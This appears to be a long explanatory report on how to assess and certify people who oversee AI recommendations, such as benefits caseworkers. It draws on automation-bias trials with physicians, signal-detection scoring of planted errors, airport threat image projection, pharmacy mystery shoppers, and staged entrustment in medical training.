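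Verification also needs careful wording, because overseers can mistake checking the AI's own citation for checking its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. But when the advice came with a supporting citation, they resisted wrong advice 35% of the time instead of 92%, and adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%. The physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citation changed their minds. The result is still a good reason to require overseers to check the answer against a source they found independently. A real regulation can support a wrong recommendation if it is last year's version or covers a different benefit.

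Overriding takes effort as well as judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. If a caseworker has to fill in two screens to change an amount, the assessment should require the same two screens, because a test with a single "reject" button would make the skill look more common than it is.

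Stopping the system is useful only if someone can do the work without it. The white paper's summary cites a multicentre colonoscopy study in which endoscopists' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22% after three months of AI assistance. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but the fall is large enough to take seriously. Cao and colleagues recommend practice sessions with the AI switched off. For the caseworker, that could mean deciding a few complete files by hand each month.

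### Whether training changes behaviour

Observing overseers is expensive. It would be much cheaper to train them, test their knowledge and assume that they will behave accordingly. Several recent experiments are relevant to that assumption.

The most direct study is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's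 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the difference was probably larger in the cases where the second group's advice was flawed.

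Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It does show that people already qualified in the subject were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of relevant training, even though they were free to ignore it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial by the same team. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

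The result is encouraging, but the wide interval is consistent with a very small benefit, and the trial didn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The result also complicates certification, because a physician who catches errors with the traffic light may miss them without it. An assessor should therefore test overseers on the screen they will use.

Adding a warning is cheaper than redesigning a screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings in a fictional medical task. Participants classified tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether they had more dark or light cells, which people could do well without help. A simulated AI gave correct recommendations except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.

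In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. By the second half of the assisted phase, the "20% wrong" group was making fewer errors on the critical samples than the group that read neither. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the others. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias made participants less likely to keep making the AI's mistakes after it was disconnected. But in a third experiment, with 243 people, participants who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than those who worked without AI.

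After the first experiment, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group that had received no information came closest, estimating 22.3% when the true figure was 16.7%, but it also made the most errors on the critical samples. A quiz question about the system's error rate would therefore have ranked the three groups in nearly the wrong order.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of automation bias was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among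 the public, but the cadets were no less reluctant to follow correct advice. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't establish why the cadets showed less automation bias.

*The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found that AI use was widespread and verification habits were weak. Respondents with formal training in research methods disclosed their AI use more consistently, but the survey did not find that they verified more consistently. These are self-reports, and people may describe their habits too generously.

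None of these experiments involved officials deciding claims, and most used short, artificial tasks. I would not conclude from them that training is useless.

Neither physician trial compared trained with untrained people, and a course based on practice with wrong outputs might work better than one based on explanation. But attendance records would have been the same for every physician in the Pakistani trials, whether or not they followed the planted errors.

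A knowledge test is still useful as a quick first step. A caseworker who can't say that the system miscounts one-off payments is unlikely to look for them, so an office can reasonably require caseworkers to pass the test before taking up an assessor's time with observation. The test can largely cover one of the nine skills, stating where the system fails, and part of another, reading uncertainty. Assessing the rest requires a sample of the person's work.

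### The caseworker's list

The table applies the nine skills to the benefits office, which makes them specific enough to assess. It also sorts them by what they mainly depend on. General skills would be useful with almost any AI system, domain skills depend on knowing benefits work, and system knowledge concerns this one product.

| Mainly depends on | Skill | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|---|
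| General skill | Overriding and escalating | Corrects incomes and amounts alone; refers suspected fraud and hardship requests to a senior colleague with a specific question |
| General skill | Recording reasons | Notes the deciding fact, document and rule for every refusal and every changed recommendation |
| Domain skill | Checking inputs | Compares the income, rent and household size on the screen with the payslips, tenancy agreement and form |
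| Domain skill | Forming an independent view | Enters monthly income from the documents before opening the recommendation, if pay is irregular |
| Domain skill | Verifying outside the AI | Looks up the current income limit in the published rules |
| Domain skill | Telling wrong outputs from right ones | Reverses the refusal based on €1,800, and leaves a correct refusal in place |
| System knowledge | Stating where the system fails | Names one-off payments as a weakness and points to where they appear on a payslip |
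| System knowledge | Reading uncertainty correctly | Explains that the score reflects how clearly the system read the documents, so a high score is no evidence that it applied the right rule |
| System knowledge | Stopping the system | Suspends it after three wrong refusals for the same reason in a day, alerts the system manager and decides the remaining files by hand |

The boundaries between the three kinds of skill are rough, since telling wrong outputs from right ones draws on all three, and even a general skill such as escalation depends on the office's rules about who may decide what. But the distinction helps an office see which skills a change affects. A new version of the software may fix the back-pay error and introduce another, which makes the caseworker's knowledge of the system out of date but not their knowledge of the income rules. If the caseworker moves to disability benefits,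 their domain skills need a new assessment even if the software stays the same.

Experience in the job isn't enough. A caseworker who has decided claims for years may know the income rules by heart but not know that the AI system miscounts back pay. A general AI literacy course won't teach this either, because it can't cover every product's weaknesses.

When a caseworker fails, the assessor can use the same distinction to find out why. Suppose the caseworker accepts the refusal of the applicant with €600 in back pay. If they believe that back pay counts as regular income, they need to learn the benefit rules. If they know the rule but assumed that the system applied it, they need to learn about the system. If they knew both but never opened the payslip, another course is unlikely to help. The assessor should then look at how many files the caseworker had to finish that day and watch them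 work through more cases.

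## Testing error detection with cases whose answers are known

An assessor who watches a caseworker deal with €600 in back pay learns whether the caseworker caught one error on one day. To estimate how often the caseworker would catch such errors, the assessor needs many AI outputs whose right answers are already known. Some are known-error cases, meaning outputs with an error that somebody planted or confirmed beforehand, and the rest are correct. The caseworker reviews the whole set without knowing which is which. The assessor then calculates the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the caseworker rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the caseworker rejects.

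Without a test on cases whose answers are known, anyone planning human review has to guess what share of errors reviewers will catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, then also tries 60% and 100%. An office that tested its own reviewers could use their measured rate instead of an assumed one.

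### Building the test

The assessor starts by choosing the errors. In the benefits office, these might be one-off payments counted as regular income, an income limit from last year's rules, a missing household member and a rent figure copied from the wrong document. Some errors should favour the applicant, since a caseworker who examines only refusals will miss overpayments.

The size of the errors also affects the score. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked 12 people with teaching experience to review them. The reviewers caught 29% of the errors that moved a rating by two points on a five-point scale, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A test built from €600 errors will probably give a higher hit rate than one built from €40 errors, although a €40 error is enough to make an applicant lose the benefit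 if it puts their recorded income over the limit.

Two experienced officials should then decide each file separately, from the documents alone and without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they disagree, the assessor should leave the file out until someone settles the point. This screening reduces the number of usable cases. Dong and colleagues altered 34 ratings but discarded eight because the experts didn't clearly agree or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. One researcher set the study's reference answers after reading the AI's comments, which could have pulled the answers towards the AI's view, though the results barely changed when the team used the experts' own ratings instead. The officials also need to check the supposedly correct outputs, because a candidate who spotted an overlooked error would be marked wrong.

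A set of 100 files might contain 20 wrong outputs and 80 correct ones in random order, and the candidate wouldn't know the proportions. Some of the correct outputs should look suspicious, such as a refusal for an applicant who received back pay but earns too much even without it. Otherwise a caseworker could seem good at detecting errors by rejecting every file that mentions back pay. Wixted (2026) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* that researchers surprisingly often test people with items of only one kind. The forced-error examples in the Spanish guide have the same limitation.

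The time limit should match the job being certified. If caseworkers have five minutes per file, 100 files take more than eight hours, which the assessor should spread over several days. Research on airport security screeners suggests that pace matters as well as time at the screen. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image inspection, but Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that screeners in a laboratory kept up their performance for a full hour. In a four-month field study for the same thesis, the hit rate fell with time only when screeners had many images to get through per minute. Giving candidates ten minutes per file therefore doesn't test them for a job that allows only five.

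The assessor should record detection and correction separately, since a caseworker can notice an error and still enter the wrong amount. In the teaching-video study, reviewers who were shown a planted error disagreed with it 44% of the time but revised their own rating only 21% of the time, compared with 17% when the AI was right. Part of the gap between disagreement and revision is harmless, since a reviewer whose own rating was already right had nothing to change. But in the benefits office, the recommendation takes effect unless the caseworker acts, so an unreported suspicion does not help the applicant.

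The assessor also needs a rule for scoring referrals. Referring a wrong output to a senior colleague with the right question could count as a hit, and referring a correct one could count as a false alarm unless the office's procedures require the referral. The assessor should set these rules and the pass mark before anyone takes the test.

### Separating judgement from caution

Neither rate means much alone, because a caseworker who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100% and one who accepts everything has no false alarms. Signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence, uses both rates to measure separately how well people distinguish wrong cases from correct ones and how readily they judge a case to be wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair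 AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used it in two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted, much as the caseworker checks an income figure taken from a payslip.

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything beyond a personal threshold. Two formulas describe the result:

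d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), shows how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. It is 0 for someone who rejects both equally often. The criterion, c, shows the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output. It is positive for someone reluctant to reject and negative for someone who rejects readily.

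Suppose reviewer A catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, which gives d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Reviewer B catches 95% of wrong outputs but rejects 50% of correct ones, which gives d′ = 1.64 − 0 = 1.64. The table applies these rates to 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 50% |
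| d′ | 2.12 | 1.64 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.82 |
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 980 | 98 | 490 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 14% | 4% |

B catches three more errors than A but also rejects 392 more correct outputs, or about 130 for each extra error caught. The office would miss this difference if it counted only the errors caught. If every rejection means ten minutes of recalculation, A's rejections take 19 hours and B's take 85. An office might still accept the extra work where a missed error could leave a family without money for food.

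False alarms do much more harm if a rejection changes the decision. If each one turned a correct recommendation into a wrong decision, A would leave 102 wrong decisions, compared with 20 for the AI alone. When errors are this rare, a rejection should lead to a closer check, not automatically reverse the recommendation.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. A gets 898 of the 1,000 outputs right and B gets 509, but someone who approved everything unread would get 980 right. Accuracy can mislead even when the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of item. Wixted compares one person with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate and another whose rates are 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2.

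A badly placed threshold and a low d′ also need different remedies. Instructions and incentives can move a reviewer's threshold, so B might improve simply by learning how many of the rejected recommendations were correct. A low d′ is harder to fix because it suggests that the reviewer lacks knowledge, evidence or time.

The formula doesn't work for a perfect score because z(100%) is infinite. Wixted describes a standard correction that subtracts half a case, so 20 out of 20 becomes 19.5 out of 20, or 97.5%.

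A's lead over B is less secure than the table suggests. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of wrong outputs vary just as much as impressions of correct ones. Buser concludes that this doesn't hold for X-ray images, where impressions vary more for bags that contain a threat, and favours a related measure called dₐ:

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of impressions for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. Studies of X-ray screening put it at about 0.6. With that value, dₐ is 1.95 for A and 1.99 for B, which is practically equal. A benefits office is unlikely to know the ratio for its own recommendations, so it should report both rates next to d′ and avoid ranking people on d′ alone when their false-alarm rates are far apart.

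### How many wrong outputs a test needs

If A's 80% comes from catching 16 of 20 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so A could be missing four errors in ten or fewer than one in ten. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71–87%.

B caught 19 of the 20 errors, which gives an interval of about 76–99%. This overlaps with A's interval, so the smaller test can't reliably show which of them catches more errors. It can show who raises more false alarms, because it contains more correct outputs than errors. If A rejects 8 of the 80 correct outputs and B rejects 40, the intervals are about 5–19% and 39–61%. The uncertainty in these rates also makes d′ uncertain, and A's could plausibly be anywhere between 1.4 and 2.9.

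These intervals also assume that the planted errors are a random sample of the errors the reviewer will meet at work. A test made up of 20 versions of the back-pay error is closer to one question repeated 20 times. A caseworker who knows about back pay would catch nearly all of them, and the assessor would learn almost nothing about whether that caseworker can spot outdated income limits.

An office can't wait for enough errors to occur naturally. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a candidate would have to review 5,000 files to see 100 errors, which would take more than 400 hours at five minutes per file. The assessor therefore has to raise the share of errors, which changes the task.

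### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Buser reproduced it in the laboratory with X-ray images. Someone who rarely finds a target becomes less inclined to report one, so their hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall, even if they can still distinguish images with targets from those without as well as before. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns of a similar loss of vigilance among people who monitor automated decisions that seldom go wrong.

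A test with a high error rate can therefore overstate the share of errors a candidate will catch at work. Suppose one output in five is wrong on reviewer A's test, but only one in 50 is wrong in A's job. Suppose also that A's d′ stays at 2.12 while c rises from 0.22 on the test to 0.80 at work, a shift whose size is invented for illustration. A's hit rate would then fall from 80% to 60%, and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 3%. A would have been certified for catching 16 errors in 20 but would catch only 12 in 20 at work.

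Candidates may score low even on a test that overstates their ability. In the teaching-video study, more than a quarter of the ratings shown were planted errors, and reviewers caught fewer than half of them, with a 10% false-alarm rate. Those pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.1, well below A's.

A lower share of errors would make the test more realistic but much longer. The alternative is to add cases with known errors to ordinary work, a few at a time, until there are enough to judge how well the person detects errors.

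### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have tested screeners this way for years because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Threat image projection inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives into the images of passengers' bags, usually in 1–4% of cases. When screeners press a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. It also displays a message if they miss a fictional threat. The EDPS presents this as a model for keeping overseers of automated decisions alert.

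It was long uncertain whether threat image projection could also measure an individual screener's skill. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommended combining data over time and using a large, representative library of threat images. In its data, the reliability of the scores exceeded 0.7 for checked baggage but was at most 0.58 for cabin baggage.

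In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. For each half-year, they randomly split every screener's results into two halves and compared the hit rates, repeating this 10,000 times. If the halves agree closely, the score depends little on which images the screener happened to see.

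Reliability rose with the number of projected threats, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. Doubling the length of a test therefore raises a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.82.

About 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. In the five half-years when the hit rate was below 90%, the number needed ranged from 93 to 123. Later, most screeners scored near the top, which left little difference between them to measure, and the number needed rose to 189 in the last half-year. Familiarity with the images may have contributed, since the airport replaced only some of them each year.

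A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for an individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. Reaching that level required between 159 and 211 projected threats in those five half-years. Granting or refusing a certificate has such consequences, so 100 cases would be too few by this standard.

The team also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint in their bags. The number of screeners tested is 474 in the abstract but 468 in the description of the final analysis. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, after adjusting for the item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and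 the type of machine.

This is good evidence that the scores reflect a skill that matters at work. But the analysis used an average of 1,072 projected threats per screener, from the six months before and after each covert test, so it doesn't show that 100 cases would predict a later test equally well. Screeners also caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a 90% score on projected threats doesn't mean a screener will find 90% of real ones.

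The study contains no usable false-alarm data either. The system reported only total numbers of rejected bags, and many of those bags were rightly rejected for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

### Mystery shoppers in Malaysian pharmacies

Covert tests can also compare examination results with performance at work. Bakhtiar, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking assessment for practice readiness*, studied 57 third-year pharmacy students at Monash University Malaysia. The students had passed a practical examination with simulated cases and then started placements in community pharmacies within 12 weeks. Trained mystery shoppers visited each student once and acted out scenarios from one of the examination's three stations. The students knew that someone would come, but not when or who.

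The students' median score was 91.67% in the examination and 0% with the mystery shoppers. Twenty-two students scored above zero with the shoppers, and the best reached 57.14%. Yet the pharmacists supervising the placements had rated 49% of the students as able to assess customers' symptoms with only occasional direct supervision.

A student could score 0% on a visit despite doing some things right. Safety-critical steps were all-or-nothing, so forgetting to ask about allergies before recommending an antibiotic could reduce the score for a visit to zero. The examination score covered all three stations, so a single omission lowered it much less. If the supervising pharmacist stepped in to help, the student automatically failed that part of the visit. Chance also has a large effect on the score from a single visit, and logistics partly determined which students received a visit.

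The correlation between the two scores was only 0.14. This is weak evidence about whether the best examination candidates also did best at work, because 61% of the students had a mystery-shopper score of zero, leaving hardly any variation to compare. In interviews, five students described phone calls, lunchtime queues and customers with no patience for questions. The students were also handling such cases independently for the first time, so the performance of experienced caseworkers might drop less between the examination and the job.

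Even with these allowances, the drop is large enough that an office shouldn't certify people on an examination alone. The airport scores came from ordinary shifts and did correlate with the results of covert tests. Two studies of such different jobs can't prove that testing people during ordinary work predicts their performance better than an examination does, but that is the more plausible assumption.

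### What carries over to AI outputs

A benefits office can likewise mix a few test cases into ordinary work. A caseworker who reviews 40 files a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would see 100 planted errors in about four months. Another official can recheck a sample of the caseworker's rejections to get the false-alarm data that the airport lacked.

The figure of 100 doesn't apply to caseworkers who compare documents with rules. It comes from screeners at one airport searching images for objects, and it depends on how much those screeners differed from one another and how hard their images were. An office with dozens of caseworkers could split each person's results in half and calculate its own reliability figure. A small office couldn't do this precisely and would do better to look at the confidence interval around each person's score.

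Test cases based on AI errors also go out of date faster than test images of knives. The airport replaced at least 10% of its threat images a year, but a benefits office could need a new set of cases after every software update.

Some outputs have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a system that selects job candidates for interview. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as unfair under a minimum rate that the system's provider has set for itself. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. It is an open question whether the deployer's overseer has to accept the provider's definition of unfairness.

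If an assessor scored this as a planted error, a candidate could fail for holding a defensible view of fairness. The EDPS says reviewers need guidance on what counts as a good decision when a task involves discretion. The assessor could use that guidance to write a separate part of the test, in which candidates must notice the difference in rates and refer it with a clear reason. Whether they thought the selection unfair would not affect their hit rate. Hardship requests in the benefits office could go in the same part.

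Planted errors can look artificial. According to earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport thought about a third of projected threats looked unrealistic. The same can happen with AI recommendations. If an assessor changes the income from €1,200 to €1,800 by hand but leaves €1,200 in the list of reasons, candidates can find the error just by spotting the mismatch, and they may tell colleagues what to look for.

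Errors the system has actually made avoid this problem, if the office has enough of them. To create more, the assessor could remove the words "back pay" from a copy of the payslip, run the system on it, and put the original payslip back in the test file. The wrong income, the reasons and the confidence score would all match, because the system produced them together.

### Keeping planted cases away from real applicants

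A projected bomb can't hurt anyone, since it exists only on the screen. After spotting one, the screener has to inspect the bag's image again without it. A planted refusal is more dangerous, because if the caseworker misses it and the letter goes out, an applicant could lose a month's income.

Spain's guide avoids the danger by confining forced errors to test environments, and an initial examination can do the same. Testing during ordinary work takes more care. The office should never alter a recommendation for a real applicant. It can place copies of closed files in the queue, with invented names and dates, so nobody is waiting for the decision. The software must stop these files from triggering letters or payments or changing real records, and someone other than the caseworker's assessor should check that it does.

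Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat. A caseworker who suspects an error could similarly relax on learning that the file isn't a test, even though a real applicant's income is at stake. The system should therefore reveal that a case was planted only after the caseworker has finished the file, and should give no message about real cases.

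Planted files also take time from real ones. If 3% of a caseworker's 40 daily files are planted and each takes five minutes to review, they take about six minutes a day. The office should count them towards the daily quota, so that no applicant gets a more hurried review because of the test.

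## How staged entrustment works in medical training

Even when an office knows a caseworker's hit rate, someone still has to decide whether a colleague checks all of the caseworker's decisions, a few of them or none. Hospitals make this kind of decision about trainee doctors every day, because trainees have to practise on real patients before they are fully competent.

Training programmes often grade trainees on general qualities such as communication, professionalism and medical knowledge. In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors instead decide how much supervision a trainee needs on a particular task. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) mentions chairing a meeting with a patient's family as one such task. A supervisor may struggle to say whether a trainee's communication deserves a 3 or a 4, and neither mark shows whether the trainee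 could run that meeting alone. A supervisor deciding whether to stay in the room must also think about what could go wrong for the family.

### Describing the task

An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of professional work that a supervisor may hand over to a trainee once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. It can be as small as taking a patient's temperature or as large as running a hospital ward. A trainee can have the competence to perform an EPA but can't "have" an EPA, because an EPA is the work itself.

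The work must also make a real contribution. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (Ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) gives the example of a student who ranks the possible diagnoses after seeing a patient. If a supervisor always reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it, the student gets useful practice, but the supervisor has not entrusted them with anything.

Their guide divides a full description into eight parts. The table applies them to treating cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens. The title and the risks come from the guide, and the other cataract entries are simplified illustrations.

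| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The activity, worded like an item in a job description | Managing patients with cataract |
| Specification and limitations | What the activity includes and which cases it leaves out | Includes examination, surgery and follow-up; leaves out children |
| Risks in case of failure | The harm that poor performance could cause | A torn lens capsule, a detached retina, infection inside the eye, anxiety, unnecessary cost |
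| Competency domains | The general abilities that matter most | Medical knowledge, technical skill, communication |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | What the trainee needs before the supervisor steps back | A passed simulator test and a set number of supervised operations |
| Information sources | The evidence for the decision | Observed operations, case discussions, complication records |
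| Supervision level and stage | How much independence to expect, and when | Supervisor nearby by the third year; unsupervised by the end of training |
| Expiry | How long entrustment lasts without practice | One year without operating |

The limitations matter most when the technology is new. Surgeons who have taken a voluntary course in robotic surgery may use the robot at their own discretion, and the profession has debated whether to certify them for a wide range of operations or only specific ones. A written limit would establish which operations each surgeon is certified to perform.

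Ten Cate and Taylor added the part on risks to an earlier version of the framework. Assessors tend to think about how failing would affect the trainee, and they often promote a struggling trainee because they lack firm grounds to refuse. Listing possible harms reminds them of the patients that trainee will treat.

A required number of procedures makes sense as a minimum, but reaching it doesn't prove skill. The guide cites a colonoscopy study by Spier and colleagues. The usual rule allowed trainees to work independently after 140 supervised examinations, but it took 500 before every trainee in the study succeeded 90% of the time.

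Entrustment needs an expiry date because skills fade without practice. Some tasks require practice every week or month, while skill in other tasks declines little over several years without it. A doctor whose entrustment has lapsed can give up the task or work under supervision until others trust them again. The training institution can set the date but can't enforce it once the doctor has left, so regulators or employers have to enforce it.

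Doctors may also need closer supervision when they change workplaces. Ten Cate and Taylor want hospitals to recognise entrustment earned elsewhere, but note that a doctor who handled complicated births alone in a general hospital may need supervision again in a specialist centre that takes only the hardest cases.

### The five supervision levels

Ten Cate's standard scale describes what the trainee may do and where the supervisor is.

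| Level | What the trainee may do | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe, without performing the task | The trainee only watches |
| 2 | Perform the task | Direct: the supervisor is in the room and ready to step in |
| 3 | Perform the task | Indirect: the supervisor is outside the room but quickly available |
| 4 | Perform the task unsupervised | Distant at most |
| 5 | Supervise less experienced trainees | The trainee is now the supervisor |

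Formal decisions usually concern a move to level 3, 4 or 5. The move from level 2 to level 3 is probably the most important for patients, because a supervisor who has left the room can no longer stop a mistake as it happens.

Some programmes use finer steps. Schumacher, West and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, studied US paediatric programmes that rated many tasks on an eight-level scale. At one level, the supervisor double-checked all of the trainee's findings, and at the next, only the key ones. Several other tasks were rated on a five-level scale, where unsupervised work was level 5, not level 4. A certificate should therefore describe the supervision in words, since the number alone could mislead an employer who uses a different scale.

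### Help given and help needed next time

Supervisors can record how much help they gave or judge how much the trainee will need next time. The Zwisch scale records how much autonomy the supervising surgeon allowed during an operation, according to a report on surgical training from MDedge, a medical news outlet. Someone else who was in the operating theatre could check this record.

But the help a trainee received isn't always the help they needed. A surgeon may take over from a capable trainee because the operation is running late. Trainees can also get too little help. Participants in *Bridging the gap*, a study in emergency medicine, said that first-year doctors sometimes had to work with little supervision when the department was busy. A scale that recorded only the help given would overstate how ready these doctors were to work independently.

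Supervisors use a forward-looking scale to make a recommendation. On the form that ten Cate and Taylor suggest, they state which supervision level the trainee is now ready for, based on what they have seen. According to *Entrustable professional activities* (2024), a book chapter on common confusions about the method, entrustment is always a decision about the future and never a report of supervision already given. Many scales with "entrustment" in their name fit this description poorly, and *Assessing Trainees and Making Entrustment Decisions* (2020) warns that some are only weakly related to decisions about autonomy.

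A certificate should be based on whether the trainee can be trusted to work with less supervision next time, but this is harder to check than how much help the supervisor gave. Two supervisors can agree on everything a trainee did and still disagree about whether to let the trainee work alone. It makes sense to record both the help given and the recommendation, so that a reviewer can see when a supervisor kept stepping in but still recommended independence.

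### Decisions on the day and decisions by committee

Supervisors make most entrustment decisions on the spot, as when one tells a trainee to admit a patient and discuss the case in the morning. Such a decision covers one patient on one occasion and depends not only on the trainee but also on how strict the supervisor is, how difficult the case is and who else is available. In *Bridging the gap*, doctors said they supervised closely or took over when a patient was unstable, however well they knew the trainee.

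A formal decision, which medical educators call summative, also applies to future patients, so the trainee may do the task at the stated level from then on. Ten Cate and Taylor compare it to awarding a professional credential and want it to rest on several kinds of evidence. Many programmes give the decision to a clinical competency committee, a group of educators who review the trainee's record. The committee can see whether the trainee performed well consistently with different patients and supervisors, which a single supervisor is unlikely to know.

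Committees still need enough observations, and the number depends on the task and the stakes. Ten Cate and Taylor object to committees that calculate a result from the number of assessments, having seen this lead to worse decisions. They treat the expected number as a guideline and leave the decision to experts. The committee can then take into account that a trainee's ten good reports all came from easy cases. This also makes the decision harder to challenge, so a committee should record its reasons when it considers more than the number of assessments or decides against what that number suggests.

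US medical schools piloted formal decisions on whether students about to graduate were ready to work under indirect supervision. *Comparing Entrustment Decision-Making Outcomes of the Core Entrustable Professional Activities Pilot, 2019-2020* covers 732 students in two year groups. The share of decisions that found a student ready rose from 43.4% in 2019 to 60.1% in 2020. The schools also had more workplace assessments in the second year, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the students had improved. For five activities, including handing over patients and obtaining informed consent, the schools had few assessments in either year and judged few students ready, so a "not ready" decision can mean that nobody has watched the student do the task.

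In Schumacher and colleagues' study, committees at 23 programmes made 25,503 decisions about supervision levels for 1,987 paediatric residents, who are doctors in specialist training. In 14% of reports, the committee said it couldn't judge the resident on that task. By the end of training, the share of residents who had reached unsupervised practice was at least 90% for only eight of the 17 tasks, and it was 58% for common behavioural and mental health problems. A single overall grade would have hidden these differences. The study didn't follow the residents into practice, so it can't show whether the committees were right.

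### What supervisors weigh besides skill

According to *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020), clinicians consider more factors when they entrust a trainee with patients than when they only assess performance. In the 2016 article, ten Cate names four conditions for trust: ability, the one tests usually measure; integrity, which includes honesty about mistakes; reliability, or working consistently and carefully; and humility, which means knowing one's limits and asking for help. Ten Cate and Chen add agency, the willingness to take initiative.

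These qualities matter more as supervision decreases, because a supervisor outside the room cannot see that a trainee is out of their depth and finds out only if the trainee notices the problem and calls.

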